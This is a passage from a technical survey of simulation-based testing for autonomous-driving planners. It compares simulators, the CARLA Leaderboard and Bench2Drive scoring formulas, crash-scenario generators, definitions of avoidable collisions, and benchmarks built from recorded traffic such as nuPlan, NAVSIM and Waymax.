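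Simulated traffic that always reacts promptly can hide a dangerous manoeuvre, because the modelled drivers avoid a car that a real driver looking at a phone might have hit. A run without collisions is therefore partly due to how well the modelled drivers behave. Recorded traffic has the opposite problem. It cannot react, so it will drive into a car that a real driver would have let in.

The third step can also go wrong. Simulators occasionally fail to register a collision, which then disappears from the results.

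### Choosing a simulator

The table compares the main simulators used in published studies. CARLA is the most widely used for complete driving systems. Simcenter Prescan (Siemens) and CarMaker (IPG Automotive) are commercial tools. Software-testing researchers used Prescan in some early searches for failures in driver-assistance systems.

| Simulator | Sensors | Vehicle physics | Other traffic | Determinism | Licence and status in 2026 |
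|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Rendered cameras, lidar and radar | Rigid bodies with a wheel and tyre model | Rule-based or scripted | Needs a fixed time step and fixed seeds, and is not guaranteed | Open source (MIT), in wide use |
| BeamNG.tech | Rendered cameras, lidar and others | Deformable bodies, the most detailed of the open-road tools here | Rule-based or scripted | Has a deterministic mode | Proprietary, free for many researchers, maintained by BeamNG |
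| MetaDrive | Simple cameras and lidar | Rigid bodies | Rule-based or replayed | Repeatable with a fixed seed | Open source (Apache 2.0), in use |
| CommonRoad | None; the planner receives positions directly | A choice of equations, from a point mass to a multi-body model | Fixed paths, or reactive through the traffic simulator SUMO | Repeatable when paths are fixed | Open source (BSD), from the Technical University of Munich |
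| LGSVL | Rendered cameras, lidar and radar | Rigid bodies | Rule-based or scripted | Seeds for other traffic | Source code public, discontinued |
| Prescan, CarMaker | Detailed sensor models | Detailed | Rule-based or scripted | Depends on the set-up | Commercial, maintained by their vendors |

A camera-based lane keeper must be tested with rendered images, but a planner that receives exact positions can be tested much faster without them. CommonRoad is designed for such planners. Each of its benchmarks has an identifier that specifies the vehicle model, cost function and scenario, so the identifier and the planner together almost fully specify the test. Saying only that a controller was "tested in CARLA" leaves the map, version, other traffic and scoring rules unspecified.

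Experiments that used the LGSVL simulator are now harder to repeat because LG Electronics no longer supports it. LG released LGSVL as open source, and researchers liked it because it connected easily to Apollo and Autoware, two complete open-source driving systems. AV-Fuzzer, a well-known tool from 2020, used it to search for failures of Apollo. LG stopped active development at the start of 2022 and later closed the online service that supplied maps and vehicles. Recent versions needed this service to set up a simulation. The source code is still public, but repeating these experiments also requires old copies of the maps and vehicles and a substitute for the service.

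Researchers have since moved to other platforms. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware in AWSIM-Labs for *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*. They first had to extend the simulator so that oncoming cars could make U-turns and swerve. A failure found in LGSVL may not reappear in another simulator, since simulators can give different results for the same test.

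### The CARLA Leaderboard and its driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard ranks complete driving systems on fixed routes through towns, countryside and motorways, in weather that includes rain and fog. Along the routes, the car encounters merging traffic, crossing pedestrians, emergency vehicles and other scenarios. It may carry up to eight cameras, four radars and two lidars, and a separate competition track also provides a detailed map. Participants may not use the simulator's internal data, such as the exact positions of other cars.

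The specification is a list of infractions with weights. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the driving score of a route as

driving score = R × P, where P = 1/(1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

R is the percentage of the route that the car completes, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the weight of that type. The final score is the average over all routes. Version 2.0 used the same product R × P but multiplied P by a fixed factor for every infraction, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*.

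| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Weight c in 2.1 | P after one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

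Driving too slowly and getting stuck in a scenario also cost points, and distance driven off the road does not count towards the score.

Two runs can both score 50 under the current formula. In the first, the car completes the route but hits a pedestrian, so R = 100 and P = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In the second, the car drives half the route without an infraction and then stops permanently. The software ends the run after 180 seconds because the car is blocked. Being blocked has no weight, so R = 50 and P = 1.

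The score does not distinguish between the two cars, although the first may have killed someone and the second is useless but harmless, unless it stopped in the fast lane of a motorway. The next table adds two more runs, both at an adequate speed.

| Run | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes after hitting a pedestrian | 50 | 50 |
| Stops halfway without an infraction | 50 | 50 |
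| Finishes after running four stop signs | 41 | 50 |
| Finishes after hitting five vehicles | 8 | 22 |

The two formulas give nearly the same score after one infraction but differ more as infractions accumulate. CARLA's organisers introduced the new one in March 2025 because participants had learned to raise their scores by deliberately stopping early. Suppose a car hits other vehicles at a steady rate of eight collisions per full route. Under the old formula, it would score 100 × 0.6⁸ = 1.7 if it finished, but about 9 if it stopped after a quarter of the route. Under the new formula, it would score 15 if it finished and about 10 if it stopped at the same point.

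A car still has an incentive to stop when the danger lies in one known place. After completing 90% of the route without an infraction, it has 90 points. If its probability of hitting a pedestrian on the last stretch is above 20%, it scores more on average by staying put. Stopping may even be the right decision. A less welcome effect of the scoring is that each further collision loses the car fewer points than the one before. On a completed route, hitting the first pedestrian deducts 50 points, the second 17 and the third 8.

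The organisers advise against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1. The software also reports each infraction separately and the number per kilometre, which are far more useful than the scores for judging safety. Recomputing the penalties is a sensible check, because the sample output on the pages for both versions gives a penalty of 0.8 for a run with one red-light violation, while the formulas give 0.70 and 0.71.

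Scores on the long routes are very low. Wizwand's *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Town 13 Leaderboard 2.1 (val)*, a second-hand collection of results, lists a best driving score of 5.1 out of 100 in March 2026. The car completed 42% of the distance, with 1.6 collisions per kilometre and an average penalty factor of 0.217. The average score is lower than 42 × 0.217, or about 9, because the car tended to collect more infractions on the routes where it got further.

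### Bench2Drive and longer routes

A benchmark can hardly rank systems when nearly all of them score close to zero, so Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark from 2024, uses 220 short routes, five for each of 44 scenarios. The scenarios test merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. Most of the systems tested are end-to-end models, neural networks that turn camera images into a planned path or driving commands.

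Its simplest measure is the success rate, the share of routes the car completes in time without any infraction. *nuCarla* (2025) cites rates of only 16.36% for UniAD and 15.00% for VAD, the two models that came with the benchmark, on routes of about 20 seconds. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, lists much higher rates for newer models, with AutoVLA at 57.73%, SpaceDrive+ at 55.11% and ORION at 54.62%. *CLEAR* (2026) claims a higher success rate than the methods it compares against, after further training with closed-loop reinforcement learning.

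AutoVLA succeeded on 127 of the 220 routes and failed on 93. Its lead over SpaceDrive+ is about six routes, and a different choice of routes might well reverse it.

Bench2Drive also reports a driving score, which can be much higher than the success rate. In the survey, a model called MindDriver has a driving score of 65.48 but succeeds on only 39.55% of routes. An infraction makes the route a failure but only reduces its driving score, so a model can earn most of the available points while breaking a rule on most routes. However, *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the success rate ignores the severity of failures, so running a stop sign counts the same as hitting a pedestrian.

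This driving score, too, can be computed in two ways. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that the older CARLA protocol multiplies the score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction. The Bench2Drive protocol reports speed separately as "efficiency" and allows more time. The model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first protocol and 73.86 under the second, so an eight-point lead in a results table could be due to the protocol alone.

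Bench2Drive still multiplies its penalties, and *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the score that way. So a "CARLA driving score" in a recent paper may follow either formula. The choice of formula matters less on Bench2Drive than on the Leaderboard, because a 20-second route leaves little time for several infractions.

Success on short routes does not imply success on long ones. If a car had a 58% chance of passing each 20-second stretch, independently of the others, it would pass ten in a row about 0.4% of the time. On Longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with long routes, *CLEAR* reports that all the earlier methods in its comparison failed every route. Its own reinforcement learning improved the results considerably.

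*BLUE* (2026) describes Fail2Drive, a test with 100 standard routes and 100 that contain rare, difficult situations. Much worse performance on the difficult routes would suggest that a model has learned the usual scenarios but not how to drive safely in general.

### SafeBench

SafeBench, released in 2022, is also built on CARLA, but it adds traffic designed to cause crashes. It has eight types of scenario, including a pedestrian stepping out, a car running a red light and an unprotected left turn. Four algorithms generate specific versions of these scenarios by adjusting the movements of the other road user. The controllers originally tested were trained with four reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG, SAC, TD3 and PPO), and their inputs ranged from a few numbers to camera images.

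The specification has ten measures in three groups: safety (such as the collision rate), completion of the route, and driving style (such as harsh acceleration). A weighted sum combines them into an overall score, so smooth driving can partly offset collisions. The main published results are from 2022. The original experiments found a trade-off between performance in ordinary and in safety-critical scenarios, so a controller's rank in normal traffic is a poor guide to its rank in an emergency.

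SafeBench uses collision rate to evaluate both controllers, which should have a low rate, and scenario generators, which should produce a high one. A generator can therefore score well with scenarios in which no driver could have avoided the crash.

### The SBFT competition on virtual roads

The self-driving track of the SBFT competition, which is attached to a yearly workshop on software testing, had no other traffic for a long time. Participants wrote tools that generate roads, and a tool succeeded when the car left its lane. The roads were flat and set in a grass field in sunny weather, according to *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023). The 2024 edition used the same set-up.

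*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) reports results for two drivers in BeamNG.tech. BeamNG.AI is the simulator's built-in, rule-based driver, and Dave-2 is a neural network that steers from camera images. Each tool had six three-hour runs per driver, and the table gives averages per run.

| Tool | BeamNG.AI: tests | BeamNG.AI: failures | Dave-2: tests | Dave-2: failures | Final score |
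|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 312 | 41 | 204 | 17 | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 343 | 49 | 232 | 2 | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 366 | 167 | 243 | 3 | 0.13 |

OptAngle found by far the most failures of BeamNG.AI but came last because those failures were mostly alike, and so revealed few different weaknesses. The final score rewards diversity, measured by features such as the curvature of the road and the car's steering.

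The two drivers also faced different tests, so the neural network's better results in the table don't show that it is the safer driver. BeamNG.AI could drive at up to 70 km/h and failed only when more than 85% of the car was outside the lane. Dave-2, the neural network, was limited to 25 km/h and failed once 10% of the car was outside. Taking a bend at 70 km/h requires almost eight times as much sideways grip as taking it at 25 km/h.

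In 2025 the competition switched to regression testing, which means deciding which existing tests to rerun after the software has changed. It received one tool that year (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*, 2025). In 2026, participants had to order tests to reveal failures as early as possible. The tests came from a set of 32,580 that earlier studies had run in simulation (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, 2026).

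The competition's main measure, APFD, is close to 1 if all the failing tests come early and about 0.5 if the order is random. The only entrant, ITEP4SDC, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.50 for random ordering. However, it produced an ordering for only 5,941 test suites and failed on 35,659, and the average leaves out those failures. The result concerns how to save simulation time, and the competition no longer provides new evidence about how often a driving system fails.

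### How generators search for crashes

A traffic scenario generator searches in the same way as the falsification tools for Simulink models, but it varies the behaviour of other road users to find changes that bring the car closer to a crash.

PAFOT, a tool from 2024, divides the surroundings of the car under test into eight positions, such as front-left or directly behind. A scenario specifies which position each other car moves to next and at what speed. PAFOT keeps the scenarios with the smallest distances and times to collision, combines and mutates them, and repeats. ChatScene instead uses a language model to describe a dangerous situation and assembles a program for it from stored code fragments.

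Both methods can produce crashes that the car under test could not have avoided, because the easiest way to cause a crash is often to steer another car into its side from a metre away. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that most methods for generating critical scenarios ignore the vehicle's physical limits and create situations that it cannot handle.

Scenarios with unavoidable crashes distort comparisons between cars as well as crash totals. Suppose crashes are unavoidable in 60 of 100 generated scenarios. A perfect car would still crash 60 times, while a car that also crashed in half of the avoidable scenarios would crash 80 times. The second car would look only a third worse, despite 20 avoidable crashes.

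### When is a crash avoidable?

Calò, Arcaini and Ali, in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a crash avoidable if the same car with different path planner settings would have avoided it. They search for such crashes in two ways. The first method finds a crash and then looks for settings that would have avoided it, while the second searches for both together. The second finds more avoidable crashes, because the first often finds crashes so severe that no settings would have prevented them.

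This definition is useful because it points to a repair. But as Tran and colleagues point out, it applies only to one planner and misses crashes caused by faulty perception or a flaw in the planner's logic.

Tran and colleagues replace the car under test with the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's model of a careful driver. This simulated driver first has to notice the danger, then takes 0.4 s to judge it and 0.75 s to start braking. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, a car that crashes in the same scenario has failed. They found such failures in Autoware and in six end-to-end driving models. The simulated driver only brakes, so steering may prevent some crashes that it cannot avoid.

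*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) uses a third definition, under which a collision is avoidable if both the camera and the lidar detected the other road user in at least 90% of the 60 frames before impact. Those 60 frames leave ample time to stop at the 3 m/s used in the tests, but would not at motorway speed. The other two definitions are based on a calculation of stopping distance and a search through possible manoeuvres.

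*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) finds that the estimated share of preventable collisions depends strongly on the chosen model of a human driver. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a model of a driver who is always attentive. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness* states that no human driver is always attentive, and it excludes cases in which another vehicle hits the car from behind.

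### A comparison that filters out unavoidable crashes

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) compares three scenario generators by how many collisions they produced and how many of those were avoidable. Each run took place in CARLA on a multi-lane map with two hostile cars and lasted up to 60 seconds. The paper's own generator, also called Teach-to-Crash, uses a small language model to write the scenarios and a stronger one to redirect the search when it stops improving.

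A crash counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance is v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m. The car drives at up to 60 mph in Setup A and at about 48 mph in Setup B. Each generator ran ten times in each setup.

| Setup and generator | Collisions per 100 scenarios | Share avoidable | Avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios |
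|---|---|---|---|
| A, ChatScene | 52.4 | 23.6% | 12.4 |
| A, PAFOT | 77.7 | 30.9% | 24.0 |
| A, Teach-to-Crash | 91.1 | 39.8% | 36.7 |
| B, ChatScene | 75.7 | 78.7% | 59.5 |
| B, PAFOT | 80.5 | 30.8% | 24.7 |
| B, Teach-to-Crash | 90.5 | 80.3% | 72.5 |

In Setup B, PAFOT causes more collisions than ChatScene but fewer than half as many avoidable ones. An engineer who chose a generator by total collisions would pick PAFOT and spend most of their time on crashes that the car could not have prevented.

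The car's speed strongly affects the labels. By the formula above, the car needs about 57 m to stop from 60 mph but only 37 m from 48 mph, which may partly explain why ChatScene's avoidable share rises so much. PAFOT's share stays the same. Ghazal and colleagues suspect that PAFOT sometimes places a hostile car right next to the tested car, where a lower speed would help little.

Teach-to-Crash has one advantage in the comparison, because it is prompted to produce avoidable crashes and its language models are given the label of each recent crash, while the other generators are not directed towards avoidable crashes. It is also doubtful that the stronger language model contributes much, since scenarios written with its guidance make up 78% of the scenarios in Setup A and account for 77% of the collisions.

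Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and describe the label as weak evidence of a correctable fault. The rule leaves out reaction time. Including the careful driver's 1.15 s for judging and braking would increase the distance needed at 60 mph from 57 m to about 88 m, and a crash with 70 m of clear road would change from avoidable to unavoidable. The rule can also err when another car strikes from behind, because braking would make matters worse even with a clear road ahead.

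Most of these crashes also provide no evidence about learned control, because the car under test used CARLA's built-in, rule-based autopilot. Ghazal and colleagues did test a learned driving model, TransFuser, with Teach-to-Crash in Setup A, and 84% of its collisions were avoidable under the rule. That is over twice the share for the autopilot in the same setup, but they did not run the other two generators against TransFuser.

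*Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety* reports that its generator produced up to 80 accidents an hour, and that an ideal system acting two seconds before impact could have avoided more than 90% of them. This figure is not comparable with PAFOT's 31%, because an ideal system is a generous standard.

### Crashes that require foresight

Checking only the last seconds before impact can miss earlier bad driving. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, a car at 50 km/h may be unable to avoid a crash, but a careful driver would have slowed down before reaching the van.

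*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates tests that a car can pass by reacting from those that require anticipation. It adds a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to recorded traffic replayed in MetaDrive, and controls how long this hazard is visible before the possible collision. A program tries up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering. If one works after the hazard appears, the test is "reactive". If one works only when the car can see the hazard earlier, the test is "anticipatory". If none works either way, the test is unresolved, because a manoeuvre outside the list might still have succeeded.

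In matched encounters with cyclists, a longer warning time, measured from first sight to contact, reduced the collision rate of PDM-Closed, which chooses among candidate paths, from 59.1% to 5.5%, but increased that of the learned planner LatentDriver. A test with only one warning time could therefore rank either planner first, depending on the time chosen.

Ma and colleagues also used the successful manoeuvres to retrain LatentDriver. Its collision rate in new reactive tests fell by 54.8 percentage points, but it drove an average of 12.7 m less than before when the hazard was removed. Some of the added safety may have come from driving more slowly everywhere, which the collision rate alone would not show.

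## Driving tests built from recorded traffic

A recorded drive contains the car's sensor measurements, the movements of other road users and the human driver's actions. For example, a recording might show a delivery van blocking the lane and the driver passing it on the left. Researchers use such recordings to test a planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path.

The test that takes the least computation feeds the planner recorded sensor data and measures how far its proposed path is from the human driver's. If the human drove around a van, a planner that waits behind it scores badly, even though waiting is also safe. The test also can't show whether the planner would recover from a small steering error, because the recorded car always follows the human's path. The WOD-E2E benchmark partly addresses the first problem by comparing the proposed path with three reference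 paths that people have rated from 0 to 10, as described in *SimWAM* (2026).

A second kind of test moves a simulated car along the proposed path for a few seconds while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. It can check whether the car hits something or leaves the road, so waiting behind the van is acceptable. But the planner still makes only one decision. If an oncoming driver slowed down for the human driver in the recording, that car will also slow down for a planner that pulls out without warning.

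The most demanding option is to rebuild the scene in three dimensions and render new camera images from wherever the car goes. This makes the test closed-loop, so errors can build up as they would on the road. The test can still miss failures that depend on details the reconstruction lacks, or on behaviour the other cars never show.

| Benchmark | Recorded data | Length of a test | What responds to the car | Score |
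|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,282 hours from four cities | 15 s | Other vehicles, optionally | Penalties times a weighted average |
| NAVSIM v1 | 120 hours from nuPlan | 4 s | Nothing | Penalties times a weighted average |
| NAVSIM v2 | nuPlan scenes and rendered views | Two stages of 4 s | Other vehicles | As v1, with more terms |
| Waymax | Waymo's motion dataset | 8 s | Other road users, optionally | Separate measures, such as collisions |
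| NeuroNCAP | nuScenes | A few seconds | Camera images | 0 to 5, by impact speed |
| HUGSIM | Four public datasets | Varies | Camera images, some added cars | Driving quality times route completion |
| AlpaSim challenge | NVIDIA's recordings | About 20 s | Camera images | Progress, or zero after a failure |

### nuPlan and the cost of imitating the driver

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, which uses recordings of human drivers in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The dataset excludes heavy rain and night driving, which would have made the automatic labels less reliable. The planner receives exact positions and a map instead of images, so the test can run closed-loop without rendering, but it cannot reveal perception errors.

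In nuPlan, other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow the intelligent driver model (IDM), the gap-keeping rule described in the previous section. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements. nuPlan also has an open-loop score, which measures how closely the planner's predicted path matches the human driver's over the next eight seconds.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on all three scores in 1,118 scenarios.

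| Planner | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, IDM traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 53 | 50 | 82 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 59 | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 50 | 54 | 86 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 93 | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 93 | 92 | 84 |
| The human's recorded path | 94 | 80 | 100 |

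The planners' open-loop ranking is nearly the reverse of their closed-loop ranking. For the first six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score with replayed traffic is −0.89. PDM-Open has the best open-loop score of the six, yet it receives only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other road users.

PDM-Hybrid shows how poorly the open-loop score measures driving. It uses a small network to correct the path from PDM-Closed, but only the part more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives the same as it does with PDM-Closed, while the open-loop score doubles.

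PDM-Closed has an advantage in closed-loop tests too, because it generates 15 candidate paths, simulates each one and picks the best with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score. It also relies on IDM, the rule that moves the simulated traffic, but this seems to matter less because the planner does equally well against replayed traffic.

The human driver's path scores 14 points lower when IDM controls the other cars. That path suited what the recorded drivers did, but it is fixed and can't adapt when the other cars behave differently. Differences between planners in reactive traffic may likewise come partly from how well each one suits the simulated drivers. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces IDM with learned traffic models and reports that this shows the strengths of learned planners better.

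### How NAVSIM computes its score

NAVSIM tests planners that use cameras and laser scanners. In each test, the planner receives up to 1.5 seconds of real sensor data and produces one four-second path. A simulated car follows that path while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording. The planner's output never affects its input, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version of NAVSIM as an open-loop test with simulation-based measures.

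*NAVSIM* (2024) defines the score of a scene as

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 without such a collision, 0.5 after hitting a static object and 0 after hitting a road user.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed could cover safely.
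- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car, at any moment, would soon hit something by continuing at the same speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if the acceleration and its rate of change stay within limits, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one planner passes the van smoothly, with safe margins and 80% of the possible progress. Its score is 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. A second planner makes full progress but clips an oncoming car, so its weighted average is (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58. A third waits behind the van throughout and gets the same weighted average, (0 + 5 + 2)/12. The multiplication separates the two by lowering the score for the crash to zero and leaving the score for waiting at 0.58.

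This protection works only within a scene. The final score is an average over thousands of scenes, so progress in some scenes can still make up for crashes in others. One more crash per 100 scenes lowers a planner's score by at most one point out of 100, which the planner can recover by raising its progress by 2.4 percentage points in every scene.

The organisers made the test hard by removing scenes in which a car that holds its speed and heading scores above 80. That car scores 79 on the unfiltered data and 21 on the 12,000 test scenes that remain. The organisers also removed scenes in which the human driver scores below 80, and the human scores 94.8 on the remaining scenes.

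The best learned planners now score almost as high as the human driver. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for DrivoR, a camera-based planner trained on additional simulated data. However, the filter removes scenes where the human scored below 80, and a single failure on collisions with road users, staying within the road boundary or time to collision is enough to put the score below that. The human's safety record therefore looks perfect in the remaining scenes, and the human loses points almost only on progress, where DrivoR does better (91.6 against 87.5).

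DrivoR's collision term averages 99.1%, which means it caused a collision in roughly 110 to 220 of the 12,000 scenes. That is a lot for about 13 hours of driving. The test probably exaggerates the problem, since a planner on the road would not commit to a path for four seconds. Still, a score within 0.2 points of the human's doesn't mean that DrivoR drives as safely.

*S2Planner* (2026) warns against checking a published score by putting the averaged columns into the formula. For DrivoR, this would give 93.6 instead of 94.6, because some scenes fail on several terms at once and lose their points only once.

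### NAVSIM's second version

The second version adds a test of recovery. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the version's two stages. The first resembles the original test, except that other vehicles follow IDM. In the second, the planner receives images rendered from places the car might have reached after four seconds, up to 2 m to either side of the human driver's position, and makes a new plan from each. Scores from places close to the end of the planner's first path count most. The software then multiplies the scores of the two stages.

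The organisers render all the images in advance, about 12 per scene, so the planner runs 13 times per scene instead of the 80 times that an eight-second closed-loop test needs. The extended score also multiplies by terms for traffic lights and driving direction, and adds lane keeping to the average. It doesn't penalise any violation that the human driver also committed. This allows sensible manoeuvres, such as crossing the centre line to pass a van, but it can also let the planner repeat human mistakes without penalty.

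Scores are much lower on the difficult scenes of the official leaderboard. In March 2026, PDM-Closed led with 56.6, helped by exact positions, and DrivoR followed with 54.5. Many papers instead apply the extended score to the older scenes in a single stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists DrivoR at 90.1 on that version. Both DrivoR scores are called "EPDMS", so readers have to check which test produced them.

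A check on one camera-based planner suggests that artefacts in the rendered images explain little of the low scores. The planner scored 62.3 on the real images of the first stage, 61.0 on rendered copies of them, and 44.2 from the displaced positions of the second stage. Most of the loss therefore came from placing the planner in positions the human driver had not been in.

### Waymax and the realism of simulated traffic

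Waymax, which Waymo released in 2023, is a fast simulator for planners that receive positions instead of images. It starts from one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight. Researchers choose whether the other road users repeat the recording, follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) or are controlled by a learned model. Waymax measures collisions, departures from the road, progress and distance from the recorded path separately. Two Waymax results are comparable only if the other road users were controlled the same way in both.

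The Waymo sim-agents challenge tests how realistic simulated traffic is. Each entry receives about one second of a scene and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every road user. Scoring is based on how much probability the 32 versions gave to what really happened, measured on features such as speed and distance to the nearest object. The leading entries in 2025 scored just under 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a real driver could have done several things and the model has to spread its probability over all of them.

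Recorded traffic contains hardly any crashes, so benchmarks score a traffic model lower if its cars collide. This penalty makes the simulated traffic more realistic on average, but it also means that a high score does not show whether the model can produce the inattentive driver who appears once in thousands of hours, whom a safety test needs more than another typical driver.

### Rebuilding what the cameras see

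Simulators that reconstruct sensor data fit a three-dimensional model to recorded images and render it from new positions. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. The rendered images tend to get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path.

NeuroNCAP, from 2024, adds danger to recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset by placing a stationary, oncoming or crossing car on a collision course. The planner earns 5 points for avoiding the crash and up to 4 for reducing the impact speed. In the original experiments, UniAD and VAD, two networks known for accurately predicting the human driver's path on nuScenes, crashed in most runs.

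HUGSIM covers whole routes at four levels of difficulty. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes its HD-Score as the average of per-step scores similar to NAVSIM's, multiplied by the share of the route completed. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that Gao, Liu and colleagues tested, had the best collision measure of seven models, mainly because it often stopped and did not restart. It completed only 22% of the route on average, which greatly lowered its HD-Score, to 0.18.

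The three best models in that comparison scored about 0.46 over 436 scenarios. *TerraTransfer* (2026) reports 0.490, but on 88 scenarios and with two of the score's terms redefined, so it isn't clear that its planner is better.

NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) compares planners from different laboratories in AlpaSim, the company's simulator of this kind. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m or more from its route. Otherwise, the score rises with progress and reaches 1 once the car has covered 80% of the distance in the recording. The challenge is only partly closed-loop, because the camera images respond to the car's movements but all other road users repeat the recording. The scoring software also doesn't check traffic lights, so a car can run a red light and still score 1.

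### Does the cheaper test predict the dearer one?

The table gives the correlations between tests that need little computation and tests that need much more, run on the same planners. A value of 1 means full agreement. The figures for the 83 planners measure how close the relation is to a straight line, and the other figures compare how the tests rank the planners.

| Cheaper test | Closed-loop test | Planners | Correlation |
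|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path, nuPlan | nuPlan, replayed traffic | 6 | −0.89 |
| Distance from the human's path, nuScenes | Bench2Drive in CARLA | 7 | 0.36, not significant |
| One stage of NAVSIM's score | nuPlan, 8 s | 83 | 0.83 |
| Two stages of NAVSIM's score | nuPlan, 8 s | 83 | 0.89 |
| NAVSIM v1 | Bench2Drive in CARLA | 8 | 0.90 |

In both comparisons, distance from the human's path is a poor predictor of how well a planner drives. *DriveE2E* (2025) found a weaker version of the same problem with five planners in a simulator built from real traffic. The planner with the largest error also drove worst, but UniAD drove best even though VAD had the smallest error.

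NAVSIM's score correlates much better with nuPlan's closed-loop score, but the result for 83 planners is less impressive than it looks. NAVSIM's score is a faster version of nuPlan's, so the two partly share a formula. The planners were variants of only five designs and ranged widely in quality, with some simply holding a constant speed, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. They also received exact positions instead of images, so the experiment does not show that the rendered views predict how a camera-based planner would drive.

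The comparison with Bench2Drive is more independent, since it uses a different simulator and score, and planners that use cameras. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compiled it from published results. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest planners, which are in the same order on both tests. Among the other five, the rank correlation is only 0.60. Repeated runs of one model on Bench2Drive can also differ by about five points, enough to reverse the order of some planners that are next to each other in the ranking.

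SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It has the best NAVSIM results for collisions, road boundaries and time to collision, yet it ranks fifth of eight on Bench2Drive. The study attributes this to penalties for slow driving, but its Bench2Drive scores come from the protocol that reports speed separately and does not deduct points for it. Route timeouts could still explain part of the drop.

Gao, Liu and colleagues ran the same models on NAVSIM and on 433 AlpaSim scenes. Lao Siji is their adaptation of openpilot. Training in the AlpaSim simulator can matter more than anything measured by NAVSIM, which takes less compute to run.

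| Model | NAVSIM v1 | AlpaSim | Trained in AlpaSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | No |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | No |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | No |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | Yes |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | Yes |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | No |

DrivoR, WA-JEPA and AutoVLA rank in the same order on NAVSIM and AlpaSim, but the two models trained in AlpaSim overtake them there by a wide margin. openpilot comes last on NAVSIM but first on AlpaSim among the models not trained in it. Its AlpaSim score falls from 0.377 to 0.245 without the software that turns its planned path into a speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. NAVSIM uses its own controller, so it would not show how much this software contributes.

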